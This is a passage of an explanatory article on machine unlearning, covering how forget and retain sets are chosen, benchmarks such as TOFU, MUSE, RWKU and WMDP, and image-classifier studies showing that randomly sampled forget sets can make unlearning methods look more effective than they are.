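# How randomly sampled forget sets can overstate the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

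## What is a forget set, and how do researchers choose one?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data or no longer holds chosen knowledge. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the early work to privacy law. European data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased, but a company can't remove someone's records from a trained model by deleting a file, because training has spread their influence across the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The early work aimed at exact unlearning, which should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. One scheme, SISA, split the data into shards and trained a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request required retraining only the affected sub-models.

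Large language models cost too much to retrain, and most are already trained when an unlearning request arrives, so most current methods are approximate. They adjust the trained model with a short round of further training. The reasons for unlearning have also broadened. Copyright holders want books removed from models, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

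Nearly every unlearning experiment starts with a *forget set*, the examples a researcher gives the unlearning method to remove. There is usually also a *retain set*, the examples used to preserve or check what the model should still know. The forget set is easy to confuse with the *forget target* and the *test questions*. The forget target is the knowledge the researcher actually wants to remove, and the forget set is only a sample of it. The test questions are the questions or texts the researcher uses to measure removal afterwards.

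Suppose someone wants a model to forget how to bake sourdough bread. The forget target is that knowledge, wherever the model picked it up. The forget set might be 500 articles from a baking magazine, the retain set a collection of articles about soup, and the test a quiz of 100 questions on starters and proving times. Unlearning may result in *under-forgetting*, where target knowledge still appears through other wordings, routes or related facts. For example, the model may fail to complete a single sentence from the magazine but still explain sourdough when a question is worded differently. Unlearning may also result in *over-forgetting*, the loss of knowledge that was meant to stay. The model might lose knowledge of yoghurt along with bread, since both involve fermentation. Over-forgetting is a particular danger when there is *entanglement*, meaning that forget and retain material overlap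 closely in the model's internal representations (the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text).

### One set, three jobs

A single forget set can serve as the input to the unlearning method, the definition of what the model should forget, and the test of whether unlearning worked. If a customer asks a firm to delete her 40 records, those records are both the input and the whole target. A forget set can only partly define knowledge of a subject, however, because no list of documents covers everything there is to know about it.

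Testing unlearning on the forget set itself is convenient, but it shows little about whether the unlearning extends beyond that set. *EvoMU* (2026) used the biology questions of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as its forget set and then measured the drop in accuracy on the same questions. Such a drop shows that the model stopped answering those questions correctly, but not whether it lost anything else about the subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had instead assumed that the unlearning method never gets the test questions, because they wanted methods that can remove a whole body of knowledge from limited samples of it.

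Papers use inconsistent terms, which can obscure this difference. Li and colleagues use "forget dataset" for the documents given to the unlearning method. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same benchmark, WMDP, but calls the documents the "forget corpus" and the multiple-choice questions the "forget set". Two papers can therefore both report forget-set accuracy on WMDP even if only one of them describes a model trained on the questions.

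When the forget corpus and the test questions are separate, they may not cover the same facts. *SHRED* (2026) ran a rough check for this on WMDP by searching the forget corpus for the longer content words in each question's correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The check would miss a fact that the corpus states in different words, but the gap for cybersecurity is large. A method that removed only the influence of those documents would leave the model's knowledge of many test answers intact.

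### Deleting data and removing knowledge

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two goals, and the goals call for different yardsticks.

When the aim is to delete the influence of particular data, researchers compare the unlearned model with a *retrained model*, one trained from scratch without the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formally requires the two models to score about the same on any measure and any body of text. The retrained model usually scores above zero. In the paper's experiment on news articles, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, and the retrained model, which had never seen those articles, still scored 33.1. Some of the overlap with the right answers comes from general knowledge and guessing. An unlearned model that scored 0 would therefore also fail the requirement, because its score would be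 too low.

Even this retrained model is a stand-in, because nobody repeats the whole training of a language model for a benchmark. Lee and colleagues took base models that had not seen the material, then fine-tuned one copy on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone.

If the aim is to remove knowledge, unlearning should be judged by what the model can still answer, not by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. A model retrained without the 500 magazine articles will still learn how to bake sourdough from the rest of the web. Jin and colleagues point out that a single fact may come from many training documents, and that finding all of them is very hard. A developer removing hazardous knowledge wants the model to be unable to give the answers, whichever documents they came from.

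How researchers choose a forget set depends on their goal. If they want to remove the influence of particular data, the forget set is complete by definition, and the open question is how much, if at all, removing it should change the model. If they want to remove knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of the text that conveys it, and it can have any of the problems that samples have.

### How a method uses the forget set

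Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the general problem as the minimisation of a sum:

average forget loss over the forget set + λ × average retain loss over the retain set

The method adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum small. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget examples. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse, or drifts from its original state, on the retain examples. The positive number λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Both losses are averages over the supplied examples, so a part of the forget target that no example covers changes only if the effect of other examples spills over to it. Likewise, the formula does not protect knowledge that is missing from the retain set.

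Three methods recur in the experiments on language models.

- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards, lowering the probability that the model gives to the forget text. It is unstable on large models and often damages unrelated abilities.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the forget text as a set of rejected answers and makes them less likely than they were under the original model. Its push fades as the answers become unlikely, so the model breaks down more slowly than under gradient ascent.
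- **Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU)** works on the internal representations instead of the output. It steers the representations of forget text at a chosen layer towards a random direction, and holds those of retain text near their original values.

Pal and colleagues consider NPO typically strong at deleting data and RMU particularly effective at removing knowledge, which fits the benchmarks on which each method became known.

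### How researchers score the result

The simplest score is accuracy on the forget set. For an image classifier, this is the share of pictures in the forget set that the model still labels correctly, and the target is the accuracy of a model retrained without those pictures. A classifier can usually recognize a cat in a photograph it has never seen, so high accuracy on the forget set doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed.

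Researchers compare a model's output with a reference answer, often using ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a forgotten passage and use ROUGE to compare its continuation with the original. They also use it to score the model's answers to questions about the content. Low scores on both tests can mean that the model has forgotten the content or that it is ruined. On the news articles, gradient ascent and NPO without any retain term scored 0 on both tests. They also scored 0 on questions about the articles the model was meant to remember, where the original model scored 55.2.

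Membership inference tests for traces of the data. It tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. Lee and colleagues apply it to the forget set and to a *holdout set*, similar articles that the model never saw, and express how well the test separates the two as an AUC, where 0.5 means no better than guessing. Their leakage score is then

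(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

A value near zero is good. A large negative value means traces of the forgotten texts remain. If the value is large and positive, the method went too far and made those texts abnormally unfamiliar to the model, so they can still be identified. On the news articles, most methods landed near −100% or +100%. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2%, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything.

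*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting differently. For every question about a forgotten author, it computes a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased correct answer, with both adjusted for length. For example, if an invented novelist writes historical fiction, a model that learned this gives "romance" a much lower probability as the novelist's genre, so the ratio is small. The correct answer is paraphrased because the model may have stopped producing the exact sentence from its training while still favouring the fact. *TOFU* then compares the unlearned model's ratios over the whole forget set with those of a model trained only on the retain set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The resulting p-value is called the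 "forget quality". A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models.

In 2024, none of the four standard methods that Maini and colleagues tried got a p-value above 0.05 without badly damaging the model, even with only 1% of the authors to forget. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *TULIP*, average p-values of 0.97 for the 1% split and 0.72 for the 10% split on Llama-3.1-8B, with the model's general usefulness largely intact. The p-value is a crude measure, though. Pal and colleagues left TOFU out of their own study because differences above 0.1 are little guide to which method forgot more. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, because any two models are harder to tell apart with fewer questions, and the 1% split has 40 while the 10% split has 400.

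Tests of hazardous knowledge mostly use multiple choice. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right, which is the score a successful unlearning method should approach. Pal and colleagues instead report the share of wrong answers, so a perfect score is 75%. To correct for guessing, suppose a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so an accuracy of 40% corresponds to a k of 20%. Recent models start from high scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP's biology questions, which corresponds to a k of about 82% under this simple model of guessing.

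How much a model seems to have forgotten can depend heavily on the form of the question. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about a chosen person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

### How four benchmarks choose what to forget

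To build a *random forget set*, a researcher samples items from a larger pool without regard to how they are related. An *entity-level forget set* is meant to cover everything a model knows about one person, organisation or work. A *concept-level forget set* covers the ideas and uses that make up a domain, rather than separate facts. For bread, it would cover fermentation, gluten and heat, and what each is good for. Some ideas in a concept-level set will be *dual-use concepts*, which have both harmful and benign uses, so a few datasets pair harmful and benign texts on the same idea. The four benchmarks that dominate the literature on language models mix these approaches.

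**TOFU** tests whether a model can forget fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 such authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the experimenters control the only source of the knowledge and can train a model without some of the authors with little compute. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors entirely. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) explains that this means removing each author's name, birthplace, parents, books and any other associated facts. Maini and colleagues contrast this with instance-level unlearning, where the model should forget only the answer to one particular question, and they leave that variant aside.

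**MUSE** uses real texts. Its news half consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which Lee and colleagues divided at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. In its book half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopaedia about them. The book half is much more demanding because the model must forget the novels but keep general information about their world.

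**RWKU** supplies no documents. From a list of famous names, Jin and colleagues picked the 200 people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, and they give the unlearning method only each person's name and a short description. They argue that a developer rarely has the original training documents, and that handing over sensitive text a second time creates a new leak. Existing methods need text to train on, so in the experiments the model wrote texts about each person to serve as a forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 test items on the targets and 11,379 on related facts that the model should retain. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

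**WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the benchmark that concerns hazardous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions from models of how an attacker might proceed, and filtered out sensitive material. The final version has 3,668 questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. An earlier version had 4,157 questions and a different unlearning method, so figures from the two are not exactly comparable. The questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge by covering its precursors, neighbours and components.

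The forget corpora are separate from the questions. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the biology corpus consists of the research papers from which the experts wrote the questions, and the cybersecurity corpus consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that match certain keywords. Pal and colleagues note that the two corpora hold about 25,000 articles together, and that the original RMU used only the first 600. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Some later work, including Pan and Wang's, treats all three domains as targets for removal.

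| Benchmark | What should go | What the method gets | What should stay | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | All question-and-answer pairs about those authors | The other invented authors, real authors, world facts | Truth-ratio test against a model trained only on the retain set; combined utility score |
| MUSE | A random share of BBC articles, or the Harry Potter novels | The texts themselves | Other BBC articles, or fan-encyclopaedia pages | Continuation and question overlap, membership inference, utility; effects of larger and repeated requests |
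| RWKU | Each of 200 famous people | A name and short description, no documents | Neighbouring facts, general abilities | Blanks, questions and adversarial prompts; membership inference; neighbour and ability tests |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity (chemistry measured only) | Research papers and GitHub passages | General knowledge: Wikipedia text in training, the MMLU exam in testing | Four-choice accuracy, 25% being chance; MMLU accuracy |

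MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Researchers still routinely use these benchmarks. For example, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) evaluates on both WMDP and MUSE, and combines the biology and cybersecurity accuracies into one number.

WMDP comes closest to a concept-level design because its questions follow the stages of an expert's account of the danger. Its forget corpora, however, are collections of documents on the relevant topics, with no record of which idea each document teaches or what other uses that idea has.

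### Four meanings of "random"

Writers on unlearning use "random" for four different arrangements, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Researchers use *random training examples* as forget sets mainly in work on image classifiers, where, as *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) notes, the target is a class or a number of samples. If an experimenter randomly picks 5,000 of 50,000 labelled photographs to forget, almost every forgotten cat photo will have many similar ones in the remaining data. A model retrained without the 5,000 labels most of them correctly, as the original model did, so an unlearning method may have little to change. How much it has to change depends on each picture's *memorisation score*. This score measures how much more often models predict an example correctly when it was in their training data than when it was not.

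A TOFU forget set contains a random percentage of authors, though "arbitrary" might be a better word than "random". Its size defines the set, and the authors in it need no connection to one another. The set includes all 20 question-answer pairs for each chosen author. TOFU is therefore an entity-level test with an arbitrary choice of entities, and critics who call its forget sets random are referring to the lack of connections between authors.

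Researchers sample forget sets randomly from a corpus in two different ways. Lee and colleagues randomly split news articles into a set to forget and a set to retain, so two reports on the same event can end up in different sets. This split makes for a fair membership test, which needs forgotten and unseen articles of the same kind, but it separates knowledge poorly. Pal and colleagues start with WMDP's biology papers, which are all on target, and randomly draw 1%, 5% or 10% of them as input to the unlearning method. They still test on the full set of questions, so the sampling affects how much material the method has to work with but not what the test covers.

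*Unrelated forget and retain facts* can occur without random sampling. Pal and colleagues describe the retain set as typically unrelated to the target, and WMDP shows how this can happen. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts from biology and computing, but the method in the first version of their paper worked better when the retain text was plainly different in content from the forget text. They therefore trained with general Wikipedia text and published the closer sets for others to use. The distance between the two sets affects what a test can detect. When Maini and colleagues had a model forget 5% of their invented authors, its answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors less so, and its knowledge of world facts hardly at all. A test of world facts alone would have found almost no damage.

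## Do randomly chosen training examples leave much to remove?

Randomly chosen training examples usually leave little to remove from an image classifier, because the remaining pictures look much like the removed ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Challenging Forgets* on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They removed a random 10% of the training pictures and retrained a classifier from scratch on the rest. It still labelled 94.7% of the removed pictures correctly. Classifiers of this kind label practically all of their own training pictures correctly, so the original model, with no unlearning at all, was already within about five percentage points of the target, which is the retrained model's accuracy on the removed pictures.

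A membership test supported the same conclusion. It classified only 12.9% of the removed pictures as absent from the retrained model's training data, although all of them were absent.

Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, go further and argue that a random forget set contains no information to remove. If a model is trained on most of the data and then on a forget set from the same distribution, the boundaries it draws between classes barely move, so removing the forget set should barely move them either. They also find random requests ambiguous, because someone who asks a company to forget a few scattered pictures might mean those pictures or everything of the same kind. In their experiments they mostly removed whole classes, where there is plainly something to remove. On CIFAR-10, the original model labelled 92.9% of the chosen class correctly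 and the retrained model 0%, because its training data had no pictures with that label.

Their argument holds on average but not for every picture. The missing five points come from pictures that the model labels correctly only because it trained on them.

### The memorisation score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, borrow a measure of this from earlier work on why classifiers memorise. For a training picture x with label y:

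memorisation score = P(a model trained on all the data labels x as y) − P(a model trained on all the data except this picture labels x as y)

The probabilities are shares of repeated training runs, which differ in their random starting parameters and in the order of the data.

Suppose two photographs are labeled "cat". One shows a tabby on a sofa. Of the models trained with it, 98% label it correctly, and so do 97% of the models trained without it, because the data contain plenty of other tabbies. Its score is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. The other photograph shows a hairless cat wrapped in a towel. It is labeled correctly by 95% of the models trained with it but only 10% of those trained without it, so its score is 0.85.

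Suppose a forget set has 95 pictures like the tabby and 5 like the cat in the towel. The original model labels about 98 of the 100 correctly and the retrained model about 93. Most of that difference comes from the five odd pictures. An unlearning method could also reach 93 by making the model mislabel five more tabbies without changing its answers on the odd pictures, and accuracy on the whole set would not reveal the mistake.

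According to Zhao and colleagues, the vast majority of training pictures have low memorisation scores, and doing nothing may be acceptable when a forget set contains only such pictures. Calculating exact scores requires training many models, so they also tried a substitute, the model's confidence in the correct label averaged over training. This average tended to be low for pictures with high memorisation scores, and calculating it took less than a fifth of the computation needed for one retraining.

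### What random forget sets did not reveal

To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues needed one number that covers both forgetting and preserving. Their *tug-of-war metric* multiplies three terms:

(1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained model, measured on the forget set, the retain set and a test set of new pictures. A method with gaps of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.92, and a perfect match scores 1. Because the gaps are absolute, making too many errors on the forget set lowers the score as much as making too few.

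They then chose forget sets of 3,000 pictures by memorisation score instead of at random. One set held the pictures with the lowest scores, one those with scores closest to 0.5, and one those with the highest. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose. The original model, with no unlearning, scored well on the least memorised pictures and very poorly on the most memorised.

*Relabelling methods*, which train the model to give the forget pictures wrong labels, showed the opposite trend. Random labelling is the basic version, and SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most to the forget set. On barely memorised pictures, these methods produced mistakes that a retrained model would not make. The retrained model itself fails on many highly memorised pictures, and there relabelling came closer to matching it than any gentler method did on CIFAR-10.

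The other property they varied was entanglement. Their *entanglement score* uses the internal representations in the original model, just before its final layer:

entanglement score = (spread of the retain set + spread of the forget set) ÷ (½ × (squared distance from retain mean to overall mean + squared distance from forget mean to overall mean))

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its members from its mean. The score is high when the forget and retain sets are both widely spread around nearly the same centre. To get forget sets with different scores, the researchers ranked all pictures by distance from the overall mean and took 3,000 at a time from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10 the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse at the high end, and relabelling methods suffered most. The researchers suggest that when a forget picture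 and a retain picture are close together, forcing a wrong label on one makes the model more likely to mislabel the other.

The more entangled sets were also more memorised, with a mean memorisation score of 0.39 in the most entangled set and 0.08 in the least, so some of the added difficulty may come from memorisation. But memorisation can't explain the collapse of the relabelling methods, because they do better on memorised pictures.

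The formula also gives random sets a surprisingly high score, because the mean of a random sample lies very close to the overall mean, which makes the denominator tiny. For 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the 45,000 in the training set, the score is roughly 13,000, about eight times that of the set labelled "high". A random forget set is therefore extremely entangled by this measure, while most of it is trivial to unlearn by the memorisation score. This combination is unusual, and no single scale from easy to hard describes it.

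Mixing pictures of different memorisation levels also made unlearning worse. Zhao and colleagues built a forget set from 1,000 pictures at each level. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retain set scored 0.849 when it unlearned the whole forget set at once. The score fell to 0.712 when they split the forget set into three random parts and unlearned them in turn, but rose to 0.937 when they split it by memorisation. The random split is a control, and it shows that working in stages does not help unless the stages sort the pictures. The best method, which scored 0.965, left the least memorised pictures alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and applied SalUn to the most memorised.

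### Searching for the worst case

Fan and colleagues searched for a *worst-case forget set*, the selection of a given size that an unlearned model still performs best on, rather than starting from a property such as memorisation. The search has two levels. At the lower level, an unlearning procedure raises the model's loss on the current selection and lowers it on everything else. At the upper level, the search shifts the selection towards pictures on which the unlearned model still has a low loss. The selection settled within about 20 rounds.

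They checked the result by retraining without the selected pictures. At all four set sizes, from 1% to 20% of the training data, the retrained model's accuracy on the worst-case set was 100% to two decimal places. Models retrained without random sets had mislabelled between 5% and 6% of the removed pictures. Accuracy on new pictures was no lower after removing the worst-case set than after removing a random one. The worst-case set therefore left even less to remove than a random set.

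They then ran nine approximate methods on both kinds of set, each containing 10% of CIFAR-10. For each method, they averaged the gaps from the retrained model, in percentage points, on four measures: error rate on the forget set, the share of forget pictures that the membership test classifies as unseen, accuracy on the retain set, and accuracy on new pictures.

| Method | Relabels forget pictures? | Average gap, random set | Average gap, worst-case set |
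|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes parameters to zero | No | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| Restarting and retraining only the last layers | No | 4.04 | 3.28 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layers | No | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB (a copy learns to agree with the original on retain pictures and disagree on forget pictures) | No | 9.91 | 0.82 |
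| SalUn | Yes | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Boundary expanding | Yes | 4.28 | 34.70 |
| Random labelling | Yes | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 6.84 | 37.22 |

Of the nine methods, SalUn came closest to retraining on random sets. On the worst-case set its gap rose from 1.89 to 24.51, and the other three relabelling methods deteriorated as badly. Anyone who picked the best method from the random results would therefore have picked one that fails on a different selection from the same data. But the five methods that do not relabel came closer to retraining on the worst-case set than on random sets, with the gap for plain fine-tuning falling from 2.00 to 1.37.

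Almost all of the rise in SalUn's figure came from the membership test, which classified 96.4% of the worst-case pictures as unseen after SalUn and none of them after retraining. Because the figure averages four measures, that gap accounts for about 24 of the 24.51 points. SalUn's errors on the forget set came closer to those of the retrained model, with the gap narrowing from 3.80 points to 0.96. Fan and colleagues warn that such a high share of "unseen" pictures gives a false sense of success. The model still labelled 99% of the pictures correctly and had only become abnormally unsure about them, so it would be wrong to read the high share as near-total forgetting.

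This kind of worst-case set is also flawed, because it catches methods that change the model too much but passes methods that change it too little. Fine-tuning only the last layers hardly changed the model. On random sets, it left an error rate of 0.02% on the forget pictures, against 5.28% for the retrained model. On the worst-case set, where the retrained model makes no errors, the same method had an average gap of 0.08, the best result in the table.

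Fan and colleagues also tried the search on a model that generates images from text, using 100 prompts that combined ten objects with ten painting styles. The model no longer drew the erased combinations properly when the ten prompts were chosen at random, but it drew them much as before when the prompts were the worst-case ten. This may not be under-forgetting, because a model that had never seen those ten combinations might draw them too, since it could learn the objects and the styles from other prompts.

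### Why typical pictures and odd pictures can both be hardest

The worst-case sets contained ordinary pictures. Fan and colleagues removed these pictures and trained a classifier only on the rest, and it performed about as well as classifiers trained on subsets chosen by dedicated selection methods. In a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, much of the worst-case set showed blonde women, a combination common in the data and easy to learn. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that odd, highly memorised pictures were the hardest to unlearn.

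The two results are compatible because they use "hard" in different senses. The search looks for pictures that the model still classifies correctly after unlearning, while the tug-of-war metric measures the distance from a retrained model. The tabby on the sofa is hard to forget in the search's sense because the model still labels it correctly whatever happens to that one photograph. It is easy by the tug-of-war metric because a retrained model would also label it correctly. The cat in the towel is easy to forget in the search's sense and hard by the tug-of-war metric.

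*Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 pictures that were especially exposed to membership tests with 100 random ones, and concluded that the exposed pictures were easier to forget. This third result from the same year conflicts with the finding on memorised pictures only if forgetting is measured by how far accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 78% on the exposed pictures and 94% on the random ones, while retraining gave 78% and 95%, so fine-tuning came about equally close to the retrained model on both. Accuracy fell further on the exposed pictures because more of it had depended on training on them.

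Which meaning of unlearning matters depends on whether the aim is to delete data or to remove knowledge. Retraining without a random tenth of the cat pictures satisfies a request to delete those pictures, but the model will still recognise cats. Fan and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest reconsidering whether retraining should define exact unlearning, because retraining cannot make a model fail on their worst-case forget sets.

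### Methods that raise the forget loss

Many unlearning methods, including the gradient ascent that language-model researchers use, work by making the model worse on the forget set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, explain why this is a mistake when the set is random. A random forget set that a model did not train on is, to that model, just another sample of new data. Its accuracy there should match its accuracy on a test set. They bound the chance of a mismatch:

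P(the two accuracies differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 3,000 examples, the chance that the accuracies differ by three percentage points or more is below 1%. The CIFAR-10 figures agree: after random removal of 10%, the retrained classifier scored 94.7% on the removed pictures and 94.4% on the test set.

A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set well below test accuracy is therefore moving away from the retrained model. It must either damage the model in general or teach it to fail on those particular pictures. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues overstate the point when they call it impossible to unlearn random sets without degrading the model, because retraining unlearns them without that damage. The bound does mean that a poor score on a random forget set should not be the goal.

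Their experiments with small classifiers support this. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, and in most runs gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either changed very little or ruined the model. When the forget set was just ten random pictures, some runs appeared to succeed, but only at certain learning rates and only if training stopped at the right moment. An engineer without retrained models for comparison would not know which learning rates to use or when to stop. Trying many settings on a small random set can therefore produce an apparent success by selection. When the forget set consisted of pictures with an especially strong influence on the model, no run showed any sign of unlearning.

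They also studied logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, with related examples in the forget and retain sets. In the cases they analysed, ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set move the model further from the retrained solution with every step, so stopping early only limits the harm.

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) study theoretically whether small updates keep a trained model near its current solution or push it away. If all the examples pull the parameters in similar directions, ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set largely cancel out, and the model stays near that solution. If the model has had to memorise the quirks of each example, the pulls are less aligned and the model moves away more easily. They conclude that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier.

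A test on CIFAR-10 added noise to the pictures so that the model had to memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 at the lowest noise level, 2.9 at the middle one and 5.6 at the highest. The runs varied so much that the losses at the two lower levels are hard to tell apart, but the loss at the highest noise level is clearly larger.

"Easier" here means that the forget loss rises faster. Chang and Khanna do not measure how close the model comes to a retrained one, and a fast-rising loss can easily overshoot the retrained model's. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so the model's loss of 5.6 was far worse than guessing. A model may well forget a memorised picture quickly and still be hard to bring to the state retraining would have produced. The noise also changed the whole dataset, whereas Zhao and colleagues picked out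 memorised pictures from an unchanged one, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

### Why repeating the draw does not validate the test

Researchers who doubt a result from one random forget set can draw several and check whether the results agree. For sets of reasonable size, they generally do. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) repeated their experiments with five random forget sets for each of ten tabular datasets, such as bank and medical records, and retrained a reference model each time.

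One of their measures is how well forgotten records blend in with retained ones inside the model. It ranks each forgotten record's similarity to its nearest retained record among the same similarities for retained records. A value of 0.50 means that the forgotten records blend in perfectly. Its standard deviation between draws was up to 0.112 for forget sets of 12 records or fewer, and at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern over ten random draws. The standard deviation of the retrained model's error rate on the forget set fell from 0.69 points when the set held 1% of the data to 0.20 when it held 20%.

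Larger samples from one pool resemble each other more closely, whatever the test measures. Researchers can use the agreement between samples to judge how precisely the test estimates the result for a typical random draw. But the results can agree and still be wrong about the requests or dangers that matter, if random draws don't resemble them.

Random forget sets vary little in how many memorised examples they contain. Suppose that 5% of 45,000 training pictures are highly memorised. A random set of 3,000 will contain about 150 of them, and almost every draw will have between 115 and 185. No realistic number of draws will produce a set made mostly of memorised pictures, like the one on which the methods in Zhao and colleagues' study behaved so differently. A random set is also very unlikely to contain every picture in a related group. If 20 photographs show the same person, the chance that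 a random tenth of the data includes all 20 is about one in 10²⁰.

Stable results were sometimes misleading in these experiments. SCRUB's error rate varied widely between trials on random forget sets but hardly at all on the worst-case sets of Fan and colleagues. Yet a method that did next to nothing scored almost perfectly on those same worst-case sets. Seo and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a classifier and got 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over five choices of class, which matched the fully retrained model. But on CIFAR-10, the classifier's internal representations still distinguished the forgotten class as well as before.

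Cosma and Finke's results also give some indication of what random sets may miss. On three image collections, including CIFAR-10, the random forget sets blended in almost perfectly before any unlearning, with values close to 0.50. They then trained a model to classify faces by gender and chose forget sets that contained every photograph of certain people. Those sets scored 0.94, 0.77 and 0.73, depending on their size, and none of the unlearning methods brought the value back to 0.50. Because both the dataset and the way of choosing changed, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from grouping by person. Some retrained models also scored above 0.50 on the tabular data, so a high value doesn't prove memorisation. Cosma and Finke list other structured deletions, such as removing data from a demographic group or a period of time, as untested.

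### From pictures to knowledge in language models

The reasoning about random samples applies to text as well as images. If a researcher removes a random part of a document collection and retrains a language model on the rest, the model should do about as well on the removed part as on other unseen documents from the same collection. When the aim is to delete data, the target is that score rather than zero.

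Photographs are a poor guide to how much a random forget set leaves to remove from a language model. A photograph of a cat contains the evidence for its label, so a model that has seen other cats can work the label out, but a question about a news article often does not contain its answer. In the MUSE experiment on randomly divided BBC articles, retraining roughly halved the score on questions about the forget set, a far larger drop than the five points on CIFAR-10, where the forget set was also random. The size of the drop depends on how much of the forgotten content the retained material repeats or implies. Removing one article changes little if ten others report the same event, whereas an invented author's birthplace may appear in a single document and be lost when that document is removed.

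The memorisation score does not transfer directly either. It concerns a single label, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers define memorisation differently for language models, where the usual concern is whether a model reproduces a text. The closest evidence among these experiments comes from a small language model that Cosma and Finke trained on medical transcripts. Its forget sets blended in almost as well as the random image sets, with values between 0.50 and 0.54. That measure describes how the model arranges texts internally, not whether it could still answer questions about them.

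Leaving the model unchanged can be right for typical pictures, but it does not help a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability, because typical, often repeated material may be what sustains that capability. The rankings of methods do not apply either, since a relabelling method that removes too much when forgetting cat pictures might remove the knowledge the developer wants gone, perhaps along with related harmless knowledge. A random sample from a corpus entirely about one hazardous subject is a different case, because every document in it is relevant to what the developer wants to remove.

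The image results are still a reason to choose forget sets carefully. The ranking of methods can reverse between two forget sets of the same size drawn from the same data, and the average score on a random set is a poor measure of how well a method removes examples that are rare or related to one another.

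## What changes when the target is a whole person or book?

Facts about one person are an obvious case of related examples. An unlearning request might list three facts about an invented novelist, Ada Brandt: her birthplace, her first book and a prize she won. That request is met when the model can no longer supply those three facts. A request to forget Brandt altogether means the model must also lose the book's sequel, her sister's name and everything else it learned about her in training, and nobody has a list of those other facts.

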